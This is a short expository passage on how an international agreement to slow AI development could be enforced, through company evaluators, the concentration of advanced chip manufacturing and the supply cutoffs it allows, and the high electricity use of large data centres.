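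An agreement to slow AI down would need some way to catch cheats. Evaluators inside companies could report breaches, but a government might hide a project from them. Chips are harder to hide, because only a few factories make the best ones and large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. The countries that host those factories could stop supplying chips to anyone who broke the agreement. If many countries learned to make such chips, an earthquake in Taiwan would be less of a threat to AI, but the agreement would be much harder to enforce.
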